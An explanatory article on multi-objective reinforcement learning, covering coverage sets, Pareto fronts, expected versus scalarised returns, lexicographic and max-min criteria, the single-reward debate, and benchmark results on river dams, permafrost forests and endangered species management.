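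*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes two situations where keeping the objectives separate helps. In the first, the weights are unknown during training but clear when someone has to choose a policy. A transport agency that buys pollution credits can't predict their price, but if it has already computed the best policy for every price, it can switch whenever the price changes. In the second, nobody can state the weights at all, perhaps because a committee has to agree on them. People find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose between actual alternatives. Members of a water board who disagree about the value of a hectare of wetland might still agree on a policy if they can compare the crop income and wetland area that each one would produce.

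### Which policies to keep

In the aquifer example, suppose the two objectives are to maximize profit and to minimize the discounted time the water table spends Low. Always pumping lightly earns more than alternating between heavy pumping and rest, and it never leaves the table Low. It therefore dominates alternating, so the designer can discard alternating without knowing anyone's weights. The choice between light and heavy pumping depends on the weights, and it switches when the penalty for a Low year is 13/9.

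A coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best policy for every preference the users might have, so what it must contain depends on which preferences the designer allows for. If every user applies a weighted sum, only policies that maximise some weighted sum matter, and MORL researchers call the set of all such policies the convex hull. At a price of exactly 13/9, every random mixture of light and heavy pumping is also optimal, so the hull contains infinitely many policies. A convex coverage set needs only one best policy for each weighting, so here light and heavy pumping are enough.

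Users' preferences may not follow a weighted sum. As *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, researchers usually assume only that a user's utility increases with every objective. Any policy on the Pareto front could then be someone's favourite. A Pareto coverage set contains one policy for each undominated outcome. This set can be very large, so some algorithms keep a smaller one and guarantee that, for every omitted policy, it includes one that is at most slightly worse.

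### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose a reservoir can run under three policies, with these total scores over the whole run:

| Policy | Profit | Wetland health |
|---|---|---|
| Irrigate | 10 | 0 |
| Share | 4 | 4 |
| Conserve | 0 | 10 |

Neither irrigating nor conserving dominates sharing. If w is the weight on profit and 1 − w is the weight on the wetland, irrigating scores 10w, conserving scores 10(1 − w), and sharing always scores 4. For any w, either irrigating or conserving scores at least 5, so maximizing a weighted sum never selects sharing. If sharing scored 6 on both objectives, any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

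Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, give a similar example in which a robot taxi has time for three rides in one neighbourhood, two in another, or one in each. No weighting of the two neighbourhoods makes the taxi serve both. A designer who trained a hundred reservoir agents with a hundred different weights would find that each agent either irrigates or conserves, and might wrongly conclude that no compromise exists.

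Tossing a coin to decide between irrigating and conserving averages 5 on each objective, more than sharing achieves on either. Roijers and colleagues explain that, in general, a designer can mix policies from a convex coverage set to match or dominate the expected returns of any other policy. The designer therefore needs the full Pareto front only if users' preferences don't follow a weighted sum and the policy has to be deterministic. Roijers and colleagues add that a coin toss can be inappropriate, for example when choosing a patient's treatment. In the reservoir, every run of the coin-toss policy sacrifices either the farms or the wetland completely.

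A manager can sometimes get the benefit of mixing by alternating between objectives. Suppose the scores in the table are yearly, and the wetland recovers fully in any year when it gets water. At γ = 0.9, sharing every year returns 40 on both objectives, while alternating between irrigating and conserving, starting with irrigation, returns 52.6 for profit and 47.4 for the wetland. D. J. White published an example of this kind in 1982. With the reservoir's numbers, alternating dominates sharing whenever γ is above 2/3. But if a single dry year destroys the wetland permanently, alternating from an irrigation year gives the wetland a return of zero.

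### Average outcomes and actual outcomes

Suppose the water board measures its utility as the square root of profit × wetland health, which is zero if either is zero. If a policy's results are random, the board can average the returns over runs and then compute the utility, which MORL papers call scalarised expected returns (SER). Or it can compute the utility of each run and then average, which they call expected scalarised returns (ESR).

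| Policy | Utility of expected returns | Expected utility of returns |
|---|---|---|
| Irrigate | 0 | 0 |
| Share | 4 | 4 |
| Conserve | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 5 | 0 |

The coin toss is the best policy by one measure and among the worst by the other. With a weighted sum, the two measures always give the same result, so there is no need to choose between them in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020) say in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that expected utility suits decisions where each individual outcome matters, such as a one-time medical treatment. Utility of expected returns suits tasks that the agent repeats many times and where the user cares about the average. The same distinction applies to resources. An agency with 100 similar, independent ponds could toss a coin for each one. The average scores per pond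 would fall between 4 and 6 more than 95% of the time, so the expected returns would describe the agency's results fairly well. With an aquifer that can't recover, or the only breeding site of a species, the agency gets only one run. Expected utility is the better measure there because the average of 5 never occurs.

Maximizing expected utility can still favor a policy that risks destroying the wetland. A policy that scored 5 on both objectives with 90% probability and destroyed the wetland with 10% probability would have an expected utility of 4.5, more than sharing. If the board considers that risk unacceptable, it has to give destruction a utility far below zero or set a separate limit on the probability of destruction.

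Most MORL research has optimised the utility of expected returns, often without saying so. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) noted that nobody had yet defined a coverage set for expected utility. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) proposed one based on stochastic dominance, which compares the probabilities of results instead of their averages. Roughly, one policy dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of results and more likely to reach some level. Sharing always reaches 4 on both objectives, which the coin toss never does, but only the coin toss can reach a profit of 10, and it does so half the time. Neither dominates, so both stay on the list, though comparing averages would have removed sharing. The paper demonstrated a learning algorithm only on problems with a single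 decision.

Maximising expected utility over many steps requires a policy with a memory. Suppose the wetland has gained 10 so far and the farms nothing, and the agent can now add either 1 to both or 10 to profit alone. Looking only at the future, adding 1 to both seems better, because the other option has a utility of zero. With past gains included, adding 1 to both gives a utility of √11, or about 3.3, while adding 10 to profit gives 10. Peng and colleagues prove that an optimal policy can base its choice on the current state, the totals accumulated so far and the number of steps left. If R is the vector of totals, r the next reward vector and t the number of steps left, then without discounting

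V(s, R, t) = the maximum over actions of expected V(next state, R + r, t − 1)

When t reaches 0, V is the utility of R. The algorithm rounds the totals to a grid and solves this equation backwards. If utility changes smoothly, there is a guaranteed limit on how far the result can be from the optimum. The running time does not grow exponentially with the number of states, but it grows quickly with the number of objectives, so the algorithm suits a board with two or three concerns better than one with ten.

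### One policy for many preferences

Training a separate agent for every preference takes a long time. A preference-conditioned policy avoids this by using a single neural network that takes the user's preferences as an input along with the state. A water board could then move a slider between profit and wetland protection and see how the forecasts change.

Weighted sums make a poor slider. For the reservoir, the policy would jump from conserving to irrigating as the weight on profit passed 0.5, and at exactly 0.5 every mixture of the two would be equally good. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, replace the weighted sum with a smooth version of the Tchebycheff utility. The ordinary Tchebycheff utility measures how far each objective falls short of an ideal value, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and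 makes the largest result as small as possible. The smooth version is

u = −τ log Σ exp(weight × shortfall / τ)

where the sum runs over the objectives, and a smaller τ brings u closer to the ordinary version.

With an ideal of 10 for both objectives and almost no smoothing, a weight of 0.7 on profit gives an expected profit of 7 and an expected wetland score of 3. A weight of 0.6 gives 6 and 4. Kubo and colleagues prove that, in any MDP with finitely many states and actions, each preference with positive weights produces exactly one outcome on the Pareto front, and that some preference produces every given point on the front. Small changes in the weights cause small changes in the outcome, as long as no weight gets too close to zero. The proofs don't cover the neural-network version.

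The method optimises the utility of expected returns. For the reservoir, a result of 7 and 3 therefore means a 70% chance of irrigating and a 30% chance of conserving, not a moderate policy. A board couldn't tell this from the averages alone, so the display should also show a sample of individual runs.

Planners who know the transition probabilities can sometimes compute the whole Pareto front exactly. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, show that when the objectives are long-run averages, the front consists of flat pieces joined at corners. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, and neighbouring corners differ in the action for exactly one state. On the edge between them, the policy randomises only in that state. Someone explaining the front to a water board could therefore move along it by changing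 one operating rule at a time. Luo and Pappas also prove that if utility increases with every objective, some mixture of at most K deterministic policies is optimal, where K is the number of objectives.

The aquifer's front has the same shape, although it uses discounted totals. It is a straight line from the light-pumping policy to the heavy-pumping policy, which differ only when the water table is High. The best randomised policy under the cap of 4.5 lies halfway along this line.

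The theorem about long-run averages applies only if, under any fixed policy, the system settles into the same group of states wherever it starts. A fishery that can collapse permanently violates this condition, because a careful policy that would sustain a healthy stock can't revive a collapsed one.

### Meeting a threshold before maximising profit

Many regulators would say that the wetland must reach a certain condition and that profit matters only after that. Thresholded lexicographic ordering expresses this priority. The user ranks the objectives and sets a threshold for every one except the last. To compare two policies, the method first caps their scores on the top objective at its threshold, so all scores above the threshold count the same. If the capped scores are equal, it moves to the next objective.

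With a wetland threshold of 4, irrigating has a wetland score of 0, while sharing and conserving both count as 4. The ordering selects sharing because it earns more profit than conserving. No weighted sum could select this compromise. However, the result is sensitive to the threshold. If the threshold is 4.1, sharing falls short of it and the best deterministic policy is to conserve, which reduces profit from 4 to 0.

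This resembles a constrained MDP, except that it still yields a policy when the thresholds can't be met. If no policy can bring the wetland to 4 in a drought, a constrained MDP has no solution, but the lexicographic rule selects the policy that gets the wetland closest to 4. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes how to turn the problem into a series of constrained MDPs. The designer checks whether a policy can meet the most important threshold, then adds the next one, and continues until no policy can meet them all.

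Some methods use a slack instead of a threshold. The user states how far a result may fall below the best achievable, for example by allowing a wetland's health to drop to 90% of its best achievable level. In a drought, that level falls and the standard falls with it, which may be realistic for the farms but could be too low for the birds.

### Why the usual learning method fails under random transitions

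The usual way to learn such a policy is to adapt Q-learning. The algorithm estimates each action's future return separately for every objective. In each state, it discards actions that miss the threshold on the top objective, then takes the remaining action with the best estimate on the next objective. This can fail if transitions are random, because the threshold applies to the whole policy but the algorithm checks it one state at a time.

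Vamplew and colleagues showed this with a small task called Space Traders. An agent carries goods to another planet and must return with the payment. It chooses a route for each trip, and the run ends if either trip fails.

| Route | Chance of success | Average time out | Average time back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 |

The aim is to take as little time as possible with at least an 88% chance of completing the whole task. The best deterministic policy is to go out by the direct route and return by the indirect one, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units on average. But once the agent has reached the other planet, the direct route back looks acceptable, because its 90% chance of success is above the threshold and it is faster than the indirect route. With that choice fixed, only the indirect route out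 keeps the overall chance of success above 88%, so the agent takes that route out and the direct one back. This also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 19.9 units, so the best policy dominates it.

A reservoir agent could make the same mistake in a more harmful direction. Suppose the regulator allows a 12% chance of losing the wetland in a year. The agent takes a 10% risk in spring, and the wetland survives. In summer, another 10% risk looks acceptable because the agent's record shows no damage. But a policy that takes both risks would lose the wetland 19% of the time. To avoid this, the agent must account for the runs in which the wetland was lost in spring, which are missing from its history of the current run. McMahan's algorithm for constrained MDPs handles the problem by dividing a budget among the possible next states in advance, but it needs a model of the resource.

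In *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) ran the standard algorithm on Space Traders 20 times and tried several fixes.

| Version | Runs that found the best deterministic policy |
|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 1 of 20 |
| Standard, learning rate reduced to zero | 0 of 20 |
| Penalty of 1 for a failed trip | 10 of 20 |
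| Penalty, learning rate reduced to zero | 20 of 20 |
| Penalty, one extra state on the direct route out | 0 of 20 |
| Averages over all runs added | 15 of 20 |

Reducing the learning rate steadies the estimates, but in the standard version it made all 20 runs settle on the same dominated policy, so noise was not the main cause of the failure. Penalising failed trips worked because it recorded the risk of the outward route in the agent's running total of expected rewards. The penalty stopped working when Ding and colleagues added a state between the choice of route and the possible failure. A designer would rarely know in advance whether a real reservoir has such a state. Adding averages over all runs helped more reliably, but the five runs that missed the best policy all ended with policies below the 88% threshold.

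Tercan and Prabhu found that the method can also fail without randomness. In their example maze, the main objective is to reach the goal and the other is to avoid bad tiles. If the only reward for the main objective comes at the goal, discounting pushes that objective's estimated value below the threshold everywhere except one step before the goal, so the agent ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action meets the threshold, and the agent has no reason to go to the goal. A wetland target that inspectors check only at the end of a ten-year permit would create the same problem.

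One proposed algorithm changes the whole policy directly. It improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold, and adjusts each update so that it does not worsen the objectives already above theirs. In a maze where the main objective was to avoid bad tiles, 7 of 10 training runs produced policies that succeeded at least 90% of the time. In a maze where the main objective was to reach the goal, 4 of 10 runs did. The standard method fails on both types of task, but with this algorithm a water agency would still have to train several agents and check each one.

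### Protecting the objective that does worst

A max-min criterion chooses the policy whose lowest expected return is as high as possible. It suits cases where several users have the same kind of interest, such as three irrigation districts on one canal. Maximising their total harvest might send all the water to the district with the best soil, while max-min gives priority to whichever district does worst.

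Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, combine this criterion with limits on other quantities. For example, the canal agent could balance the three districts while keeping a minimum flow to the wetland. Their algorithm trains on a weighted sum of the rewards and, after each round, shifts weight towards the objectives with the lowest returns. It enforces the limits with multipliers, as Lagrangian methods do. They prove that the weights and multipliers approach their optimum at a steady rate in finite problems, if the learner's value estimates are accurate enough. The method also adds a small bonus for randomness, which lowers the return by at most β log(number of actions)/(1 − γ), where β is the size of the bonus. With β = 0.01, four actions and γ = 0.9, this is about 0.14. Tests included simulated building heating and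 traffic lights with a limit on greenhouse gas emissions.

Max-min needs objectives in comparable units. In the reservoir example, the best mixture under this criterion is the coin toss, because its lowest expected return is 5, while sharing's is 4. If profit were measured in units half as large, irrigating would score 20 instead of 10, and the best mixture would irrigate with a probability of only 1/3, even though the reservoir itself had not changed. This form of max-min also compares average returns, so it does not rule out a gamble that leaves one side with nothing.

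### The dispute over a single reward

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If that is right, keeping the objectives separate may be convenient but is never necessary in principle.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Sutton and colleagues (2021) argued instead that maximising a single reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. They wrote that one reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", as well as attitudes to risk. They accepted that separate formulations such as multi-objective learning may be appropriate for particular applications, but they saw these as special cases and thought that methods for special cases don't usually generalise.

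Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that weighted sums miss compromises like the shared reservoir, and that some preferences, such as lexicographic ones, have no scalar form. They also argued that a single reward is a special case of a vector reward, with a vector of length one, rather than the reverse. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, whereas one that has seen only the combined number lacks the information to do so. They conceded that a single reward can account for some abilities, including learning, imitation and the basic use of language, but argued that it would make unsafe behaviour more likely even if it were enough for general intelligence.

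A single reward need not be a weighted sum, so the missed compromises alone don't show that the objectives must be kept separate. The designer could give the reservoir agent a reward only at the end of the run, equal to the square root of the product of profit and wetland health. Maximising the expected value of that reward leads the agent to share the water.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a single reward can represent. They consider a designer who ranks histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, as well as lotteries over histories. The ranking must satisfy five axioms:

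- Completeness: the designer can compare any two lotteries, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, this remains true when the designer mixes each of them with the same third lottery in the same proportion.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
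- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. The theorem says that a ranking satisfies all five if and only if some reward r and discount γ, both depending only on the current step, reproduce it through

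value of (step, then rest) = r(step) + γ(step) × value of rest

The end-of-run payment satisfies the first four axioms but not the fifth. Adding 10 to profit was worse than adding 1 to both at the start, but better after the wetland had gained 10, and no factor from 0 to 1 can reverse a preference. The designer can fix this by letting the reward depend on the history, for instance by including the accumulated totals in the state, as Peng's algorithm does. A designer who maximises expected utility can therefore use a single reward, provided the agent tracks those totals.

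Limits on expected values violate independence, and no memory can repair this. Suppose the regulator requires an expected wetland score of at least 5 and otherwise wants profit. The regulator prefers a coin toss between irrigating and conserving to irrigating, because only the coin toss complies. If each option is then mixed equally with conserving, the coin toss yields an expected profit of 2.5 and a wetland score of 7.5, while irrigating yields 5 and 5. Both mixtures comply, so the regulator's preference reverses in favor of the one that contains irrigating, which has the higher expected profit.

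The same limit violates continuity. Conserving is worse than the coin toss but better than irrigating, so continuity requires some mixture of the coin toss and irrigating to be exactly as good as conserving. But adding any extra chance of irrigating to the coin toss breaks the limit and makes the mixture worse than conserving. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that constrained MDPs do not always fit their definition of a goal. The max-min criterion on expected returns also violates independence, because it ranks irrigating and conserving as equally bad but ranks a coin toss between them higher.

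Bowling and colleagues neither confirm nor reject the reward hypothesis. They accept that vector rewards can express preferences that a single reward cannot, but point out that these preferences always violate at least one axiom. Whether that counts against the preferences depends on how reasonable the axioms are. Independence seems hard to give up when managing a single wetland, which will either survive or die regardless of its average score. Completeness is much less realistic for a water board whose members haven't yet decided how many jobs a species is worth. Until they decide, the theorem doesn't provide a reward to maximise, and a list of what each policy would do is more useful to the board.

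## How well multi-objective learning has worked on rivers, forests and wildlife

In simulations of real rivers and forests, the policies found by multi-objective learners have often performed worse than those from an older search method used in water engineering, or little better than a simple planting rule.

### Scoring a set of policies

A multi-objective learner produces a set of policies, so researchers compare learners by scoring whole sets, usually by their hypervolume. To calculate it, they pick a reference point that is worse than every policy on every objective. Each policy's scores and the reference point form opposite corners of a box, and the hypervolume is the total volume of these boxes, counting overlaps once.

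In the earlier reservoir example, the scores for profit and wetland health were 10 and 0 for irrigating, 4 and 4 for sharing, and 0 and 10 for conserving. With two objectives, the hypervolume is an area:

| Set of policies | Reference point (−1, −1) | Reference point (−10, −10) |
|---|---|---|
| Irrigate and conserve | 21 | 300 |
| Share only | 25 | 196 |
| All three | 37 | 316 |

The nearer reference point favours the compromise and the farther one favours the two extremes, so a hypervolume is hard to interpret without knowing the reference point. Kontak (2024), in *Measuring the Performance of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning algorithms*, adds that differences in hypervolume are hard to translate into practical benefits. A new policy close to existing ones adds little to the hypervolume, even if it offers the trade-off that people want.

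Researchers therefore report other measures as well. Cardinality is the number of undominated policies in the set, and sparsity measures how widely spaced they are. Generational distance is the average distance from each policy found to the nearest point on the best known front. The additive ε-indicator is the smallest amount that, added to every score in the set, would make the set match or beat every point on that front. A set containing only irrigating and conserving lacks the compromise, sharing, but its generational distance is still zero because both policies are on the reservoir's front. Its ε-indicator is 4, because irrigating would need 4 more on the wetland to match sharing.

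### Four dams on the Nile

Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management*, turned a simulation of the Nile into a test for multi-objective learners. It has four dams: the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam, Roseires and Sennar in Sudan, and the High Aswan Dam in Egypt. Each month for 20 years, the agent observes the month and the water stored behind each dam, and decides how much each dam releases. A full run therefore has 240 decisions. The reward vector has four parts:

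- the shortfall in irrigation water in Egypt
- the shortfall in irrigation water in Sudan
- whether the water behind the High Aswan Dam is high enough to generate power
- the electricity generated at the Ethiopian dam

Three learning algorithms, GPI-LS, PCN and CAPQL, were compared with evolutionary multi-objective direct policy search (EMODPS), a method that water engineers developed for reservoirs. GPI-LS trains next on the preference weights with the largest estimated improvement. PCN trains a network that takes the desired outcome as an input, and CAPQL trains a policy that takes preferences as an input. The results are averages over five training runs.

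| Method | Hypervolume, relative to EMODPS | Policies in the set | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMODPS | 100% | 327 | 4.0 |
| GPI-LS | 68% | 41 | 150.6 |
| PCN | 10% | 51 | 7.8 |
| CAPQL | 1% | 9 | 7.7 |

The paper's prose puts CAPQL at 10–11%, but the raw hypervolumes in its table, 2.03 million against 221 million, give 1%.

With four objectives, modest shortfalls on each combine into a large loss of hypervolume. If every policy on the EMODPS front moved 9% closer to the reference point on each objective, the hypervolume would fall by almost a third, to about the level of GPI-LS. The policies would have to move 43% closer to match PCN and 69% closer to match CAPQL. GPI-LS may therefore be less far behind than its hypervolume suggests, although its 41 policies leave wide gaps between them. CAPQL's low sparsity, usually considered a good result, comes from having nine policies bunched in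 a small region.

EMODPS and the learners had different budgets. Each learner trained for 200,000 monthly steps, or about 833 runs of 20 years, while EMODPS had 20,000 policy evaluations. If each evaluation simulates one full run, as is usual for the method, EMODPS used 4.8 million simulated months, 24 times as many as each learner. Osika and colleagues chose both budgets by observing when the results converged, so more training of the same kind might not have helped the learners much. Still, the benchmark shows only that a planner with this simulator would get better policies from EMODPS, not that EMODPS gets more out of the same amount of experience.

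The learners also explored poorly. When Osika and colleagues merged the policies from all five runs, the merged PCN and GPI-LS sets were much larger than the set from a typical single run, which suggests that each run had found a different part of the front. The merged EMODPS set was about as large as the set from one run.

Kontak had tested another method, MONES, on the same river. It generates a population of policies, runs each in the simulation and adjusts the population to increase the hypervolume. At first it learned nothing, because its policies' releases were so small that the simulator replaced them all with the minimum release, and every policy earned the same reward. Multiplying the releases by 100 fixed this, but MONES still explored less well than EMODPS and performed worse overall. Both methods evaluate a population of policies on whole runs, so that feature alone can't explain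 why EMODPS does well.

### How EMODPS searches

Giuliani, Castelletti and colleagues, in *Curses, tradeoffs, and scalable management*, set out the method in full. It starts from a formula for the release with a small number of adjustable parameters:

release = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−Σⱼ (xⱼ − cᵢⱼ)² / bᵢⱼ²)

The x's are the inputs, such as the season, the stored volume and yesterday's inflow, all rescaled to a common range. Each term i is a smooth bump, called a radial basis function, that is highest when the inputs equal its centre c and fades at a rate set by its radius b. One bump might produce a large release when the reservoir is nearly full just before the monsoon. The weights w determine how much each bump contributes. A policy with five inputs, six bumps and one dam has 66 parameters.

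The search begins with a population of random parameter lists. The computer simulates each policy over the whole period, scores it on every objective and keeps the policies that no other policy dominates. It then combines and randomly alters their parameters to make new lists, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

The algorithm scores only complete runs, so unlike a learner, it never has to estimate how much one month's release contributed to a result years later. It can therefore optimize objectives that don't break down into monthly rewards, such as the duration of a flood. Random rainfall also affects it less than it affects a learner, because the search ranks policies instead of measuring exactly how much better one is than another. And because it needs no preference weights, it can find compromises that no weighted sum selects, like the shared reservoir.

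Giuliani and colleagues tested EMODPS on the Hoa Binh reservoir in Vietnam, which generates electricity and protects Hanoi from floods. They compared it with dynamic programming, which solves the Bellman equation on a grid of states for one weighting of the objectives at a time. Each dynamic programming solution took about 45 minutes to compute, and with carefully tuned weights, the approach found only four undominated policies. EMODPS approximated the whole Pareto front in about 50 minutes.

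The EMODPS policies also did better than the dynamic programming policies over 1995–2004, which neither method had used for design. Dynamic programming guarantees an optimal policy only for the model it solves, and here that model used a coarse grid and treated each day's inflow as independent of the previous day's. Giuliani and colleagues expect that a better inflow model would have improved dynamic programming's results but required more computation.

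The same evolutionary search also produced policies that used small neural networks in place of the bumps. Some of these networks beat the bump policies on the years used for design, but the bump policies dominated all of them in the later years, probably because the networks had overfitted. The policy's simple form is therefore part of the method's advantage and may help explain why learners with neural networks fell behind on the Nile.

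EMODPS is not guaranteed to find the best policies, and the number of parameters grows with the number of dams. It also needs so much simulation that it only works where a fast and reasonably accurate simulator exists. Giuliani and colleagues used 500,000 evaluations per search, 25 times as many as were used for the Nile.

### What the river objectives leave out

None of the four Nile objectives measures the river's ecology. The High Aswan level matters only for generating power, and water that flows past the last irrigation district adds nothing to any score, regardless of what lives in it. The objectives also omit floods in Sudan, although Osika and colleagues mention flood control as a possible benefit of the Ethiopian dam. A learner that matched EMODPS exactly would still give the river's fish no weight. Keeping the four objectives separate keeps the interests of the three countries'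 farms and power stations from being lost in a sum, but it doesn't account for externalities that all four objectives omit.

Computing limits can cause such omissions. Giuliani and colleagues note that dynamic programming with many objectives takes so much computation that planners ignore sectors they consider less critical, such as irrigation and the environment. Their own test had only two objectives so that they could compare EMODPS with dynamic programming. EMODPS can handle up to ten objectives in one search, which makes leaving ecology out harder to justify.

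One study that includes it is Zatarain Salazar, Kwakkel and Witvliet (2024), in *Evaluating the choice of radial basis functions in multiobjective optimal control applications*. They applied EMODPS to the Conowingo reservoir on the Susquehanna River in the United States. The objectives cover electricity revenue, water for two cities and a nuclear power station, and recreation, along with the shortage of water for the river below the dam. A federal regulator sets a minimum flow to protect fishing there, and the shortage index is the daily average of

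(shortfall / required flow)²

A day with no flow counts as 1 and a day that is 10% short counts as 0.01, so one dry day counts as much as 100 days that are 10% short. Squaring the shortfall discourages severe shortages, but the index ignores timing. Ten dry days in a row get the same score as ten scattered through the year, although fish would probably survive the scattered days more easily. The index also gives no credit for flow above the minimum.

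Zatarain Salazar and colleagues also used a standard test problem in which a town discharges phosphorus into a lake. Above a critical level of pollution, the lake tips into a state from which it can't recover without human help. One objective is to keep peak pollution low, but its formula averages each year's pollution across many simulated futures, then takes the highest yearly average. Suppose that in one year the pollution level is 0.2 in nine futures out of ten, and 2 in the tenth, where the lake has tipped. The average is 0.38, which matches none of the futures. A separate objective, the share of years below the critical level, helps reveal the tipping that the average obscures.

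Other recent reservoir tasks differ in what their rewards include. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a collection of tests based on real problems, includes a dam-control task whose reward adds terms for meeting daily demand, preventing overflows and avoiding shortages. In *Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic Exploration* (2026), the reward for a network of reservoirs depends only on keeping water levels within a desired range. Neither reward has a term for river life. *MARLIN* (2025) makes ecology one of four goals, alongside flood safety, supply and efficiency, and specifies a minimum ecological flow.

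### Carbon and permafrost in northern forests

An agent may fail to learn an environmental objective even when the reward vector includes it. *BoreaRL* (Dsouza, Ofosu and colleagues, 2025) simulates forests growing over permafrost, ground that stays frozen all year. Each year for 50 years, the agent can plant or remove up to 100 stems per hectare and choose the share of conifers. Dense conifers take up a lot of carbon. Their branches also catch snow that would otherwise insulate the ground, so more winter cold reaches the soil, but their dark canopy absorbs more of the sun's heat in summer.

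The carbon reward is the year's gain in stored carbon, minus penalties for problems such as overcrowding. The reward for preventing thaw is

(cooling − 2.5 × warming) / 40

where cooling and warming are the year's heat flows out of and into the deep soil. Dsouza and colleagues weighted warming 2.5 times as heavily because thawed permafrost often can't be restored. A year with 50 units of cooling and 20 of warming therefore scores zero.

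The score is also limited to between −1 and 1, which weakens the protection. With no cooling, 16 units of warming give the lowest score, so 160 units can't lower it further. And because the agent adds up yearly scores, cold years can make up for a warm one, even if the thaw in the warm year was permanent.

Agents trained only on carbon raised the density to about 1,280 stems per hectare. Agents trained only on thaw kept it at 1,000 to 1,020 and shifted towards deciduous trees. The thaw agents' rewards hardly improved during training, so Dsouza and colleagues warn that the lower density may only reflect a lack of learning, rather than a strategy for protecting the permafrost.

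The carbon reward is easier to learn because it rises as soon as the trees grow. The thaw reward depends on snow, shade and summer heat over whole seasons, so the effect of planting is delayed and noisy. The forest's location also strongly affects the thaw score, whatever the agent does. The extra weight on warming seems to matter less. Under two alternative formulas without the 2.5 weighting, the thaw score of one algorithm, PPO Gated, rose from 1.5 to 2.1 and 2.4. Scores from different formulas aren't strictly comparable, but all three are small next to the theoretical maximum of about 50.

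In a harder test, the location, soil and weather changed with every run, and a single policy had to follow any preference given as input. The next table compares three such policies with fixed rules. The combined reward is the weighted sum over 50 years, averaged over test runs.

| Method | Combined reward | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum PPO | 8.5 | 84.3 |
| PPO Gated | 4.7 | 23.6 |
| Variable λ EUPG | 1.7 | 14.2 |
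| Fixed rule: aim for 1,000 stems per hectare | 4.3 | 20.6 |
| Fixed rule: restore an all-conifer forest | 4.1 | 21.4 |
| Fixed rule: leave the density unchanged | −2.5 | 11.3 |

PPO Gated barely beat the rule of aiming for 1,000 stems, and Variable λ EUPG did worse than that rule. Neither reliably followed the user's preferences. With all the weight on carbon, PPO Gated scored 7.1 for carbon and −1.5 for thaw. It scored higher on both, 8.8 and −0.2, with all the weight on permafrost. Dsouza and colleagues think the steady carbon signal overwhelmed the noisy thaw signal in PPO Gated, while the changing weights pulled EUPG in conflicting directions until it did very little.

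Curriculum PPO differs mainly by skipping some training sites. A random, untrained network gives every site a fixed score, and the agent trains only on sites that score above a threshold. If the agent does better on the accepted sites than on the skipped ones, the threshold falls and lets in more sites. Otherwise it rises. As the weight on carbon went from 0 to 1, the policy's carbon score rose from 2.5 to 10.0, while its thaw score stayed between 7.3 and 8.1. A weight of 0.25 gave 7.0 for carbon and 8.1 for thaw, compared with 2.5 and 7.8 at a weight of zero, so even a user who cared only about permafrost would have lost nothing by giving carbon some weight.

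The agent learned by avoiding the forests where the permafrost was most at risk. The accepted sites were mostly north of 60°N and had a warming potential of about 0.5 units, compared with about 8 at the rejected sites. A forester at a high-risk site therefore can't tell from an average over test runs what to expect. Dsouza and colleagues trained only one agent per method in this setting, and a different random network might have ordered the sites differently. The size of Curriculum PPO's lead over PPO Gated is also uncertain. The paper's average scores for each preference imply hypervolumes of about 120, 65 and 25, which keeps the three methods in the same order but makes the lead much smaller.

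Dsouza and colleagues conclude that some sites are bad for planting if preserving permafrost is a goal, whichever algorithm manages them and however well it does so. A government planning new forests may therefore gain more from choosing good sites than from training a better agent to manage a poor one.

### Sea otters and abalone

*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) describes an earlier experiment with a model of two endangered species, sea otters and northern abalone. The agent has to balance the two species even though otters eat abalone, a shellfish that people also poach. The agent can introduce otters, reduce their numbers, enforce the ban on poaching, split its effort between the last two, or do nothing. The reward vector contains a scaled population measure for each species.

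A standard agent maximises the equally weighted sum of the two. Siddique and colleagues instead used a generalised Gini function, which sorts the scores and gives the most weight to the lowest. In this experiment it was

2/3 × lower score + 1/3 × higher score

Suppose one policy gives two species scores of 8 and 2, and another gives both species 4.5. The first policy has the higher equal-weight sum, 10 to 9, but the second has the higher Gini score, 4.5 to 4. The Gini function lies between the sum and the max-min criterion because gains to the better-off species still count, but less than gains to the other. Its weights depend on rank, so whichever species is doing worse at the time gets the larger weight.

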